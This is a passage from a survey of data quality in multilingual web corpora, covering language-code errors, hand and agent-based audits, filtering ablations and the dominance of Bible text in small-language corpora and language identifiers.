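Each corpus in a dataset has a short language code, such as "sw" for Swahili. Kreutzer and colleagues found 83 codes that were wrong or did not follow the standard. Of these, 70 were in JW300, a parallel dataset from the Jehovah's Witnesses website that they added for this check. In JW300, 48 corpora labelled as sign languages contained text in major spoken languages, mostly English or Spanish, probably because the text came from web pages with sign-language videos. Another 12 had codes starting with "jw", which suggests Javanese, but none was Javanese.

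Reading a sample may not reveal a wrong language code. OSCAR used "als", the standard code for Tosk Albanian, for text in Alemannic German, because the Alemannic Wikipedia uses that code. The volunteers marked 93% of the sample as correct, evidently judging it as Alemannic. A developer who downloaded the "als" corpus to train an Albanian model would have got a German dialect. An auditor should therefore also look up the code in the standard.

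Some codes are valid but ambiguous. WikiMatrix has separate corpora for Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian, and a fourth for Serbo-Croatian, a term that covers all three. Neither the code nor the documentation makes clear which variety the fourth corpus contains.

### Keep, repair, rename or drop

MADLAD-400 is the largest example of an audit that changed a dataset before its release. After running their automatic filters, Kudugunta and colleagues read 20 documents in each of 498 languages and applied these rules:

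- Keep the corpus if most of the text is plausibly in the language.
- If it has noise that a filter could catch, write down how to filter it.
- If it is very noisy and no filter seems possible, mark it for removal.
- Add a note for users where it would help, for example if the whole corpus is Bible text.

The audit team marked 77 languages for removal and eventually left out 79. Their most common note was about religious text. They also noted many short documents in 42 languages, general noise in 28, boilerplate in 15 and pornography in 10. Five corpora were in a different language from their label, so the team renamed them or merged them into the right corpus. Speakers of the same or a related language checked six more that looked suspicious, and the team then discarded some and merged the others.

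Twenty documents are enough for the first decision but not enough to estimate quality. If 30% of a corpus is noise, most of a 20-document sample will be noise only about 2% of the time. If 70% is noise, the sample will contain ten or fewer noisy documents about 5% of the time. The rule separates good corpora from bad ones fairly reliably, except when about half the corpus is noise, but a corpus that passes can still be more than a third noise. Kudugunta and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a high standard.

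About a quarter of the 79 omitted entries were Latin-script versions of languages such as Hindi, Arabic and Russian, the same type that did worst in the 2021 audit. The omitted entries also include Nigerian Pidgin and Tok Pisin, which both have millions of speakers. Removing a corpus only means that the crawl failed to collect usable text, and there may still be plenty online in that language.

Filtering a poor corpus can leave very little text. Kreutzer and colleagues ran a transformer-based language identifier over the CCAligned corpora that were less than half correct. Median precision rose from 14% to 44%, but the filter lost 77.5% of recall. The Lingala corpus went from 8% to 80% correct while shrinking from about 22,000 sentence pairs to 3,000. The Oromo corpus shrank from 22,000 to 1,000 and was still 33% correct. After filtering, a builder needs to draw a new sample, because the old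 one no longer represents the corpus.

Kreutzer and colleagues recommend publishing a quality score and a list of known problems for each language, and withholding corpora that contain almost no text in the right language. For corpora of intermediate quality, documentation may be more useful than another filter, since a user who knows the language can decide what to remove.

### Re-audits of current datasets

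The problems from 2021 persist in newer datasets. In June 2026, Signoroni and Rychlý reported on 100 examples from each of several Lombard corpora, all labelled by a native speaker. Their sources included NLLB, the parallel dataset from Meta's No Language Left Behind project, and Glot500, which covers about 500 languages.

| Lombard corpus | Entries | Usable | Boilerplate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
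| NLLB, with English | 8,725,803 | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| WikiMatrix, with English | 10,435 | 25% | 6% | 69% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1,608,399 | 12% | 1% | 87% |
| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| OLDI Seed, with English (human translations) | 6,193 | 99% | 1% | 0% |

Much of the wrong text in HPLT 3.0 was in neighbouring languages, such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. In NLLB, one of the 100 sampled pairs was usable, which is compatible with a true share of 0.03% to 5.4%, or about 2,000 to 475,000 good pairs. Even 475,000 good pairs would be of little practical use unless someone found a way to separate them from the rest.

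The 2021 audit also covered Lombard in WikiMatrix and found 13% of pairs correct. Signoroni and Rychlý's figure is 31% if boilerplate counts as correct, and the gap is larger than sampling error would normally explain. The earlier corpus had 43,790 pairs and the later one 10,435, so the text was different, and the auditors may also have differed in strictness.

Signoroni and Rychlý also classified the spelling systems in the valid text. Outside the CulturaX boilerplate, most of it followed Western Lombard conventions, and they found no Eastern spelling in the OLDI Seed translations. A corpus can therefore score 99% and still contain little or nothing from one of the language's two main branches.

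HPLT 3.0 looks far better in its builders' own audit. Oepen and colleagues had speakers read an average of 348 documents in each of 23 languages. In 19 of them, the 95% interval for the share of text in the wrong language went no higher than 6%. Bosnian was the worst, at 66 to 75%. But the audit covered only languages for which the team could find speakers, and most of these have a great deal of text. Lombard was not included, and an audit that relies on available speakers can miss the corpora most likely to be bad.

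Automatic checks can cover every language but detect fewer kinds of error. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) applied script filters and duplicate removal to all non-English Wikipedias, over 340 editions, because they considered it unfeasible to find speakers for all of them. This removed 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters, since most of the removed articles were short. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its articles to exact duplication alone, many of which contained only the word for "reference". Yet 113 of the languages with the fewest resources had Wikipedias in the best of four quality groups. These checks cannot detect English text in an edition that also uses the Latin alphabet, though any reader would notice it.

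### An AI agent audits Slovak

In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent look for defects in the 26.5 million documents of FineWeb2's Slovak part. An agent is a language model that can use software tools on its own. This one, based on Claude Sonnet 5, could run statistical queries over the whole corpus but read at most 300 documents. They told it to find systematic defects but did not name any. For each defect, it had to write a rule that selects the affected documents, such as a condition on their web addresses, and count the matches.

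Three runs, costing $2.21 to $2.84 each, produced seven different rules. A native speaker then labelled documents that each rule had matched, without knowing which rule had selected them. Documents counted as defective if they were junk or were not purely Slovak. The three rules for adult spam overlap, so the table combines their rows.

| Finding | Share of corpus | Defective documents in the labelled sample |
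|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated content farm | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
| Adult spam (three rules) | 0.20–0.39% | 16 of 19, 10 of 12 and 20 of 20 |
| Mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 17 of 21 |
| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 9 of 17 |
| Supposed machine-translation farm | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |
| Random documents, for comparison | | 2 of 25 |

All three runs found the content farm, which consists of 1.4 million pages on two free hosting services. Its pages are long, so it makes up 12.3% of the words. In one crawl from early 2023, it made up 38.7% of the documents. FineWeb2's filters missed it because the pages had high language scores and no near-duplicates. Even with stricter thresholds, 86.6% of the farm's pages would have passed.

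A simple hand audit would probably also have caught it. A random sample of 100 documents would contain about five of its pages, although a sample of 20 would contain none about a third of the time. Šuppa and colleagues tested cheaper alternatives to the agent by giving the same model 300 documents to read with no tools. They chose the documents in four ways: at random, by low language scores, by disagreement between identifiers, and by high duplicate counts. Each alternative cost $1.03 to $1.22 and produced two to four rules that the speaker's labels supported, compared with two or three per agent run. The low-score sample did best. The agent had the advantage of also measuring how much of the corpus each rule affected.

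The agent missed an adult site network of 1,717 documents and an advertising widget inserted into unrelated pages, both of which the cheaper method found. A later run with a stronger model flagged four more possible problems, including 903,273 pages it classified as machine-translated, but no speaker has checked these findings. The total number of defects in the corpus is unknown, so nobody can say what share the agent found. The unsupported finding is also hard to interpret because the speaker judged only language and usefulness. The pages in that finding may be machine translations that read well enough to pass.

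All seven rules run over the full corpus in 0.7 seconds, because they use information already calculated in the pipeline and a later release. A corpus builder can rerun them on each new crawl, whereas a hand audit covers only the version that someone read.

The study is weaker evidence for smaller languages. Šuppa and colleagues ran the agent only on Slovak. They ran the finished tests on 11 other FineWeb2 corpora, but the Slovak rules did not apply there. The only defect they found was a technical one they had already seen in Slovak, language scores slightly above 1. The Slovak audit also relied on data that FineWeb2's own release lacks. The two Czech rules need labels from three additional language identifiers, and the adult spam rules need a count of profanities, so five of the seven rules cannot run even on the release's Slovak text.

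For a language such as Gilaki, the agent would also have to judge text that its underlying model may handle poorly, and most of the documents would be in other languages. It might still find large groups of junk pages by their web addresses, since this depends less on language ability. A third of FineWeb2's corpora have 100 documents or fewer, so a speaker, if one is available, can read any of these in full without an agent.

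## Whether cleaner text makes a better model

An audit measures how good a corpus looks to a reader, but it doesn't show whether cleaning the corpus will improve a model. In experiments, filtering has usually improved models, most clearly when much of the corpus was in the wrong language. Choosing well-written text over untidy text has made less difference, and strict cleaning can leave too little text to train on.

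### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair ablation trains every model on the same number of tokens, which is hard to arrange in a language with little text. *Mangosteen* (2025), which describes a Thai corpus, uses a typical design. It adds one cleaning step at a time to text from Common Crawl and trains a model on 10 billion tokens of each version. By comparison, the whole Basque part of mC4 has about 1 billion tokens. If a filter leaves only 100 million, the developer has to repeat them many times, and the experiment then measures the effect of repetition as well as cleaning.

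Other studies compare finished corpora from different builders. Those corpora also differ in size and domain, so a better score may not be due to cleaner text.

Benchmark scores need adjusting too, because a model that guesses on a four-choice test gets 25% right. Penedo and colleagues convert each score with

(score − guessing score) / (1 − guessing score)

so 40% on such a test becomes 20%. They then average the results within four kinds of task (reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and common-sense reasoning) and take the mean of the four.

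### Gains from each step of FineWeb2

Penedo and colleagues tested their pipeline by training separate models for Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish, though not every experiment covered all nine languages. Each model had 1.46 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

| Step | Effect on the average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| GlotLID in place of an older identifier | Higher in languages with more text, slightly lower in those with less |
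| Confidence cutoff of 0.3 (Swahili) | From 8.8% to 10.9% |
| Removing duplicates | −0.3 to +1.5 points |
| Quality filters | Higher in every language tested |
| Repeating moderately duplicated pages | +1.0 to +1.8 points |

The team kept GlotLID despite the weaker results in smaller languages because it covers many more of them. The figures for duplicates and repeated pages come from the longest training runs, which covered six languages.

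The team also compared FineWeb2 with CC100, mC4, CulturaX and HPLT. To check that the pipeline worked beyond the languages used to design it, they added German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese and Vietnamese. FineWeb2 produced better models than the earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of the 14 languages. In some languages, a dataset built by specialists for that language alone did even better.

Of the 14 languages tested, only Swahili and Telugu count as low-resource. The older datasets had little text in either, so any advantage FineWeb2 has in these languages may come from more text rather than cleaner text. The test included none of the smallest languages, because a few hundred pages is far too little text to train a model of this kind.

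When Shen and colleagues tested anomaly detection in the same nine languages, they also trained models on uncleaned text. These models scored lowest in every language except Thai, where filtering with fixed thresholds gave a slightly lower score (0.13 against 0.14). In Swahili they scored 0.08, compared with 0.29 after anomaly detection, and in Telugu they scored 0.02, compared with 0.06.

Further filtering can also improve text that a pipeline has already cleaned. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did better after further training on a filtered selection of FineWeb2's Romanian text than on the unfiltered version. Two different filters gave this result.

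### Better Basque text, similar scores

The best-known evidence against the value of cleaning comes from Basque. Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues (2022), in *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?*, built a corpus called EusCrawl by picking 33 websites with good Basque content, mostly news, and writing programs to extract the text from each. Native speakers then read 100 documents each from EusCrawl, mC4 and CC100 without knowing which corpus they came from. They rated 66% of the EusCrawl documents as high quality, but less than 33% of those from either of the others.

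The team trained a RoBERTa model on each corpus and another on the Basque Wikipedia. RoBERTa is a type of model that analyses text but does not write it. They fine-tuned each model on five tasks, with these F1 scores:

| Corpus | Tokens | Topic | Sentiment | Stance | Names | Questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EusCrawl | 423 million | 76.2 | 77.7 | 57.4 | 86.8 | 34.6 | 66.5 |
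| CC100 | 416 million | 76.2 | 78.8 | 63.4 | 85.2 | 35.8 | 67.9 |
| mC4 | 1,004 million | 75.3 | 80.4 | 59.1 | 86.0 | 35.2 | 67.2 |
| Wikipedia | 66 million | 70.0 | 72.4 | 53.2 | 71.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |

EusCrawl and CC100 are almost exactly the same size, so the amount of text does not explain why EusCrawl did not produce a better model. The mC4 model gained little from having more than twice as much text. The Wikipedia model did far worse, but Wikipedia is both small and limited to encyclopedia articles, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of size and content. Each model processed about 131 billion tokens in training, equivalent to some 300 passes through EusCrawl or 2,000 through Wikipedia.

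The choice of tasks partly explains the result. The sentiment and stance tests consist of tweets, which EusCrawl's news articles do not resemble. Without them, the averages are 65.9 for EusCrawl, 65.7 for CC100 and 65.5 for mC4. EusCrawl is then no longer behind, but its lead is too small to be meaningful.

All five tasks also involve understanding text rather than writing it, and Artetxe and colleagues say that quality may matter more for models that generate text. Every model was fine-tuned on labelled examples, which may make up for weaknesses in pretraining.

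Model size had a larger effect than the choice among the three big corpora. A larger RoBERTa trained on EusCrawl averaged 69.0, which was 2.5 points higher than the smaller one. The team did not train the larger model on the other corpora, so it is unknown whether a larger model benefits more from cleaner text than a smaller one does.

The study could also have missed a small benefit because scores varied between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of up to 5 points on the stance test. Many of the rejected documents were probably still useful for training a model in Basque. The most common problems in mC4 and CC100 were gaps in the text, leftover clutter, and thin or automatically generated content.

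### The same question in five more languages

Van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues repeated the test more widely in *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (2024). Professional linguists rated 200 paragraphs per corpus in 11 European languages. In the seven languages that all four corpora cover, 84% of paragraphs were proper running text in both MaCoCu (a crawl of national web domains) and OSCAR, compared with 79% in CC100 and 64% in mC4.

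The team then continued training XLM-RoBERTa on each corpus in Albanian, Icelandic, Slovenian, and Croatian and Serbian combined, and ranked the resulting models on four tasks. The models trained on CC100 had the best average rank, 1.25 (1 is best). Those trained on OSCAR, one of the two best-rated corpora, had the worst, about 3.

OSCAR was also by far the smallest corpus in most of these languages. Its Slovenian text was 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 11 for mC4, so the model went through it 96 times in training. To reduce the effect of size, van Noord and colleagues also compared the models after a fifth of the training. The OSCAR models then did about as well as the MaCoCu and mC4 models, but the CC100 models still did best. XLM-RoBERTa had been trained on CC100, which may have helped, though the team could not say how.

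The tests were limited because one of the four tasks used Google Translate output in every language, and another used it in Albanian and Icelandic.

The training experiment did not include the worst corpus in the audit, mC4's Maltese corpus, where 164 of 200 sampled paragraphs were in the wrong language or were not language at all. In the languages used for training, this share never exceeded 12%. The study is therefore evidence that models tolerate moderately noisy text, but it provides little evidence about corpora that are mostly in another language.

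### Where filtering helped most

Daðason (2025), in *Language Representation Models for Low- and Medium-Resource Languages*, filtered mC4 text in six languages by perplexity, the share of very common words, and the average length of word fragments. In each language, ordinary text formed a dense cluster on these measurements, and the filter discarded documents outside it. Daðason then trained small models (about 14 million parameters) on the filtered and unfiltered text.

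| Language | Documents kept | Average gain in points | Large block of bad text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 49% | 0.2 | None reported |
| Estonian | 52% | 0.4 | None reported |
| Galician | 25% | 0.4 | Book database entries and broken code |
| Basque | 40% | 0.8 | A small group of template Wikipedia articles |
| Nepali | 48% | 1.3 | Chinese, over a third of documents |
| Tajik | 19% | 1.5 | Mostly Uzbek, 55% of documents |

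The Nepali and Tajik corpora, which had the most foreign text, gained the most from filtering. This is partly because only these two languages had a topic classification test, where filtering helped most, by 2.6 points on average. But they also gained more than any other language except Basque on recognising names, which Daðason tested in all six languages.

The average gain over all 19 tests was 0.66 points. An effect that small would be hard to see in the earlier Basque study. Filtering also saved computing power, because it removed 41 to 81% of the training examples without a significant loss in scores.

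In Icelandic, the score for analysing sentence structure fell by 0.1 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Daðason suggests that the score may have fallen because the test contains a lot of historical Icelandic and the filter may have discarded old texts that looked unusual.

### Automatically labelled names

Noise can do more harm when it is in the labels used for fine-tuning. Lignos and colleagues tested this with WikiAnn, a dataset of Wikipedia text in 282 languages. Software marked the names of people, places and organisations, largely by transferring labels from English. Even the English part has obvious mistakes, such as "was glad" labelled as part of a place name.

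In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa to recognise names in seven African languages. One version used only MasakhaNER, a set of news articles labelled by people, and the other added all of WikiAnn's text in the same language. Adding WikiAnn lowered the F1 score by an average of 0.49 points. Scores fell in four languages and rose in three. The drops in Amharic (1.61 points) and Igbo (0.93) were statistically significant, but none of the rises was.

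More data did help when people had labelled it. In a separate experiment, combining MasakhaNER's training data from all ten of its languages raised scores in every language except Swahili, with the largest gain, 3.1 points, in Yoruba. Wrong labels may not be WikiAnn's only problem. Many of its "sentences", including two-thirds of those in Yoruba, consist of a single name, unlike the news articles in the test.

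### When a model has hardly seen the language

Cleaning matters less if a model's training data contains almost no text in a language. The 1.61 terabytes of training data for BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, included 0.07 megabytes of Akan, which has about 8 million speakers.

*Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) compared large multilingual models with a simple table of how often one token follows another. Each model was given the first half of a sentence from FLORES and scored on the probability it assigned to the real second half. The table did better than the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM in 20 of 46 languages (43%) and better than the 4.5-billion-parameter XGLM in 24 of 102 (24%). It never beat a larger version of XGLM that covers only 30 languages, most of them with plenty of text.

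The team also trained over 1,000 small models, each on one of 350 languages. The largest had 125 million parameters and used the equivalent of at most 1 gigabyte of English text. These beat the token-pair table in all 202 languages compared, and XGLM in 60 of 102. On a grammar test in 74 languages, where guessing would score 50%, they averaged 78.8%, slightly above the 78.0% scored by Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

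These results concern the amount of text and the number of languages sharing a model, not cleaning. They do show how much a small model gains from more text. Given the prompt "Goldfish are", the English model trained on 5 megabytes kept repeating "of the most". The model trained on 100 megabytes produced a grammatical but odd sentence, and the one trained on 1 gigabyte described goldfish as a species of fish found in the sea.

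### Quality against amount

Filtering improves the average document but leaves fewer documents. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this trade-off on a deliberately small random sample of Common Crawl. The sample had 670 million tokens, roughly the size of a Basque corpus. They made five filtered versions, the loosest keeping about half of the tokens and the strictest 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version for as many passes as proved useful, then measured how well the models predicted English text.

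Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on nearly all the filtered versions, and the gap showed no sign of closing. Models with 330 million or more parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the five filtered versions. This happened even though most of the unfiltered text was probably in other languages, since a filter for English kept only 28% of the tokens.

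With more text, a model needed more passes before the unfiltered version gave better results than a standard filtered version. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670 million tokens, but about ten passes with 10 billion tokens.

Mohri and colleagues explain the role of model size with a simplified mathematical model. Suppose the training text comes from several sources that the model can tell apart perfectly. If the data contains *ρ* separate patterns with strengths *σ*₁ to *σ*ᵨ, from strongest to weakest, and the model has room for *r* of them, its avoidable error is

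*σ*²ᵣ₊₁ + *σ*²ᵣ₊₂ + … + *σ*²ᵨ

A small model can't learn every pattern, so junk patterns can take the place of useful ones. Once *r* reaches *ρ*, the avoidable error is zero and the extra sources do no harm.

The assumption that the model can tell the sources apart is doubtful for closely related languages such as Nigerian Pidgin and English, which share whole sentences. Mohri and colleagues also expect harm from text that looks normal but contains false information, such as a wrong capital for France. Bad machine translation may be this kind of text, but the experiment did not test this.

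English also had more text to work with than many languages do. The 28% that passed the English filter amounts to about 190 million tokens. The pages in other languages in FineWeb2's unfiltered Gilaki corpus might do little harm to a large model, but it would still have very little Gilaki to learn from.

The results for small and large models are compatible, because Daðason's models had 14 million parameters, close to the size at which filtering also helped in English. Strict filtering is the better choice for a small model, or for one that will see the text only a few times. A developer with a larger model and enough computing power for many passes has more reason to keep doubtful pages, especially those in the right language.

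### Why the trade-off remains unsettled

Nobody has run Mohri and colleagues' experiment in a lower-resourced language, and few languages have the benchmarks it would need. Many existing non-English tests are machine-translated, and some still have English words in the questions, as Penedo and colleagues point out.

Small models also score too low for many tests to be useful. On Belebele, a four-choice reading test that Chang and colleagues ran in 121 languages, their models averaged 28.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and models with a billion parameters did no better than 28.9%. A cleaning step could improve such a model's command of the language without changing its score.

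Measuring how well a model predicts unseen text requires no questions or answers, which let Chang and colleagues compare models in about 200 languages. But the unseen text has to be clean and varied. For a language that FLORES doesn't cover, a developer may have to set aside part of the corpus for testing. If that part isn't cleaned, a model will score better for predicting its boilerplate and pages in other languages, and removing such text from the training data will seem to make the model worse.

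## How much of a corpus is religious, and why

Many of the smallest corpora consist mainly of Bible chapters, even after careful cleaning. Penedo and colleagues inspected FineWeb2 text in over 500 languages and found many corpora with almost nothing but Bible pages, Wikipedia articles or both. They then used web addresses to estimate how common this was across the whole dataset.

### Counting pages by website

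The method needs no knowledge of the languages:

1. For each lower-resourced language, calculate what share of its documents comes from each web domain.
2. Average each web domain's share over all the languages, to find the sites that supply many of them.
3. Go through the sites with the highest averages by hand and label those that belong to Bible publishers or Wikipedia.
4. Add up the labelled sites' shares in each corpus.

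The final list has 39 Bible-related sites and four Wikimedia sites, including Wikipedia and Wiktionary. These 43 sites supply more than half of the documents in 1,320 of the 1,868 corpora (70%). Penedo and colleagues attribute most of this to the Bible sites.

At least 55% of the corpora with more than 100 documents also get most of their documents from the listed sites. This is a minimum because it assumes that all 642 corpora with 100 documents or fewer are among the 1,320, which leaves 678 larger ones.

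The 70% figure combines two kinds of source, so it still does not measure how much of the text is religious. A corpus with 30% Bible pages and 25% Wikipedia articles counts towards the 1,320, although less than a third of it is religious. The list also treats everything on a site as the same kind of text. For example, it includes the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, which publishes articles on health and family life as well as scripture.

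The count misses other religious pages because averaging over all languages favours sites that publish in many of them. A parish website in a single language would rarely rank high enough for anyone to label it. Judging by their names, all 39 religious sites are Christian.

The method also counts documents, while a model learns from words. Suppose 60 of the 100 documents in a corpus are Bible chapters of 700 words each. If the other 40 are 200-word notices, the Bible supplies 84% of the words. If they are 2,000-word reports, it supplies 34%.

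### Two other counts

Kargaran and colleagues labelled religious sites and Wikipedia separately for GlotCC. The table groups the corpora by size and gives each source's share of the documents in each group.

| Documents in the corpus | Number of corpora | From religious sites | From Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 566 | 42.9% | 2.9% |
| 10–99 | 360 | 44.4% | 10.4% |
| 100–999 | 145 | 6.1% | 29.4% |
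| 1,000–9,999 | 89 | 0.3% | 26.6% |
| 10,000–99,999 | 52 | 0.05% | 9.2% |
| 100,000 or more | 63 | 0.01% | 0.1–2.2% |

In GlotCC, religious sites dominate only the smallest corpora, and Wikipedia is the larger source in every size group from 100 documents up. These size limits do not apply to FineWeb2, because GlotCC used only one complete Common Crawl snapshot and parts of two others. A language with 50 pages in GlotCC may have several hundred in FineWeb2. GlotCC also keeps duplicates, so a chapter published on two sites counts twice.

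GlotCC's figures suggest that the religious share of the small corpora would be no lower if it were measured in words instead of documents. Pages average about 1,000 words in corpora with fewer than 100 documents, compared with 660 to 730 words in the next two size groups. If Bible chapters were much shorter than other pages, the groups with the most religious text should have shorter pages on average. This evidence is indirect because the groups contain different languages.

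Kargaran and colleagues warn that their list of religious sites, which they compiled from popular ones, misses a lot of religious content, especially if it isn't Christian. The list also includes sites with many non-religious pages. The 0.01% figure for large languages is probably far too low, since languages like Russian and Spanish have many local church sites that a list of popular sites would miss.

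Kudugunta and colleagues audited MADLAD-400 by reading text in 498 languages. They noted significant amounts of Bible text in 141 languages, Jehovah's Witnesses text in 37 and Latter-day Saints text in 2. These counts may overlap, so the total is between 141 and 180 languages, or 28 to 36%. By reading the text, auditors can find scripture on any website and distinguish it from Wikipedia articles. But they did not define "significant" and read only 20 documents per language. If a tenth of a language's documents are biblical, a random sample of 20 has a 12% chance of containing none.

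MADLAD-400's proportion is lower than FineWeb2's partly because FineWeb2 covers far more languages, and most of the additional ones are very small. The two studies also count different things, so the gap does not show that web text became more religious between them.

The builder of a single-language corpus can get a better estimate by combining the methods. Suppose listed religious sites supply 50% of the words. The builder then reads random passages from the rest, chosen with probability proportional to length, and finds that 10% are religious. The religious share is about 50% plus a tenth of the other 50%, or 55% of words.

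### Bible translations where little else is online

Missionary organisations have translated scripture into many languages that have no newspaper, and often no Wikipedia. According to *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, the Bible is available in over 2,000 languages, and publishers often release it under permissive licences. Several sites on FineWeb2's list serve a single region, such as Papua New Guinea, the Torres Strait or Aboriginal Australia. In GlotCC, 380 of the 1,275 corpora are in languages of island South-East Asia and Oceania, compared with 252 in African languages.

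A single Bible can outweigh everything else in a small corpus. A Protestant Bible has 1,189 chapters, 260 of them in the New Testament, which translators often finish first. If a site gives each chapter its own page and a crawler collects them all, the Bible's share of documents depends on how many other pages exist:

| Other documents in the language | New Testament only | Whole Bible |
|---|---|---|
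| 100 | 72% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

The Bible has 1,189 chapters. If a language has the whole Bible online with one chapter per page, it needs more than 1,189 other pages before scripture makes up less than half of the total. A second translation doubles that number. FineWeb2 removes near-duplicates, which should discard second copies of the same translation.

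Real crawls will often collect fewer Bible pages than the table shows, because some sites put whole books on one page and crawlers fetch only part of many sites. About three-quarters of FineWeb2's corpora have 1,000 documents or fewer, less than a complete Bible would fill at one page per chapter. The table is therefore only a guide to how easily scripture can dominate a corpus.

GlotCC's figures support the idea that these corpora are religious because they lack other text. Its 12 largest corpora contain roughly 30,000 to 90,000 pages from the listed religious sites. The 1,071 corpora with fewer than 1,000 documents contain only about 9,000 such pages between them. Small languages have much less religious text than large ones, but the gap in other kinds of text is even larger.

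### Corpora built from Bibles on purpose

Researchers also collect scripture deliberately. The Bible's numbered verses make it unusually convenient as parallel text, because verse 5 of a chapter in one language normally corresponds to verse 5 in another. *Targum* (2026), which describes a corpus of New Testament translations, notes that developers have long used this correspondence to build translation systems and grammar tools for languages with few other resources.

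Collections of religious text have grown to cover many languages. The Parallel Bible Corpus, from 2014, covers over 1,000 languages, and a later one from Johns Hopkins University covers over 1,600. JW300, which is no longer available, covered over 300. Glot500 combines existing collections, many of them academic, and researchers often cite it as an example of how much text for small languages is religious.

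Bible translations are still used to build parallel corpora. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* (2026) describes a corpus for Tangkhul, a language of north-eastern India. Its first 31,094 rows are Bible verses, almost exactly the number in a complete Protestant Bible, followed by stories and conversations.

A Bible corpus changes what is in a web crawl when developers use it to train the language identifiers that sort the crawl.

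### Identifiers that learned from scripture

GlotLID, which sorted the text in both FineWeb2 and GlotCC by language, had to be trained on correctly labelled text in every language it covers. Its developers mostly avoided web crawls because their language labels are unreliable. The sources listed in *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) include Wikipedia, news sites, storybooks, collaborative translations and three religious collections: the Parallel Bible Corpus, Jehovah's Witnesses texts and the 1000Langs set of Bible translations.

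For most languages, only the religious collections contained any text. *ConLID* (Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2025) sorted a later version of the training text by source. That version has 2,099 labels, or 1,938 after excluding 161 placeholders. The Bible is the only source for 1,254 of the 1,938 (65%). Another 512 have the Bible and at least one other source, so 91% of the languages have some biblical training text.

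A language with no Bible translation and no other labelled text has no GlotLID label, so it gets no corpus. The 1,868 languages in FineWeb2 are therefore more likely to have a Bible translation than the world's languages in general, which makes the 70% figure a poor guide to languages outside the dataset.

Even when a language does have a label, the identifier may find only its Bible pages. Foroutan and colleagues tested how well training on scripture prepares an identifier for other text. They trained one identifier only on Bible text, using GlotLID's method, and a second using their own method, ConLID. The table gives F1 scores in percent. "More text" means at least 10,000 training sentences per language, and "less text" means fewer.

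| Test text | Standard, more text | ConLID, more text | Standard, less text | ConLID, less text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 99.6 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| News and Wikipedia | 80.0 | 80.7 | 75.1 | 74.4 |
| Stories and books | 85.2 | 86.4 | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| Chat logs, web text and translation data | 59.3 | 60.8 | 64.3 | 64.8 |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 88.5 | 88.9 | 79.6 | 80.4 |
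| FLORES-200 | 89.4 | 89.7 | 83.7 | 83.8 |

The standard language identifier was almost perfect on Bible text but scored 20 to 24 points lower on news and Wikipedia. Some of the drop may have other causes, because the tests cover different sets of languages and the labels on web text may be wrong. But scores fell on every kind of non-biblical text.

GlotLID itself shows a similar gap. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured an F1 of 93.0% on Bible text in 927 languages, compared with 68.6% on web text, though the two tests cover different languages. Kargaran and colleagues found that version 3 scored 99.1% on text from its own sources but 88.2% on the Declaration. They think the religious training text is the most likely reason for the lower score.

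An accuracy gap of this size would change the religious share only moderately. If a language has 100 Bible pages and 100 other pages online, and the identifier finds 99 of the Bible pages and 75 of the others, the religious share rises from 50% online to 57% in the corpus. To raise it to 90%, the identifier would have to miss 89 of the 100 other pages. A confidence cutoff could remove more of these pages, because the identifier probably assigns lower confidence to pages that do not resemble its training text. But these losses alone are unlikely to explain a corpus that contains only scripture.

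No one has directly measured GlotLID's bias toward religious text on a crawl. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues write that this bias has been shown, citing FineWeb2. In that paper, Penedo and colleagues suggest that GlotLID's narrow training text and the lack of other text online both helped raise the share of Bible pages, but they did not test how much each contributed. A direct test would require speakers of these languages to search a crawl for pages that GlotLID had rejected or mislabelled and record how many were religious.

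### What ConLID changes

ConLID tries to make an identifier rely less on subject matter. Its design follows fastText, but it also learns to give sentences in the same language similar lists of numbers, whatever they are about. For each sentence, training reduces

−log(*P* / (*P* + *N*))

where *P* adds up the sentence's similarity to others in its own language and *N* adds up its similarity to sentences in different languages. (Each similarity goes through an exponential function first, so close matches count far more than distant ones.) The value falls when sentences in the same language move closer together or those in different languages move apart.

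This only works with enough sentences to compare. ConLID processes 128 sentences at a time, but it has 2,099 labels, so few sentences in a batch would share a language. Foroutan and colleagues therefore keep the 2,048 most recent sentences in memory for comparison. Without that memory, the method brought no significant improvement.

They trained the full version on all of the sources and tested it on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 360 languages:

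| Languages | Number | Standard F1 | Gain with ConLID, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 training sentences | 30 | 73.8% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 or more | 330 | 90.7% | 0.7 |
| Bible text only | 95 | 78.2% | 1.9 |
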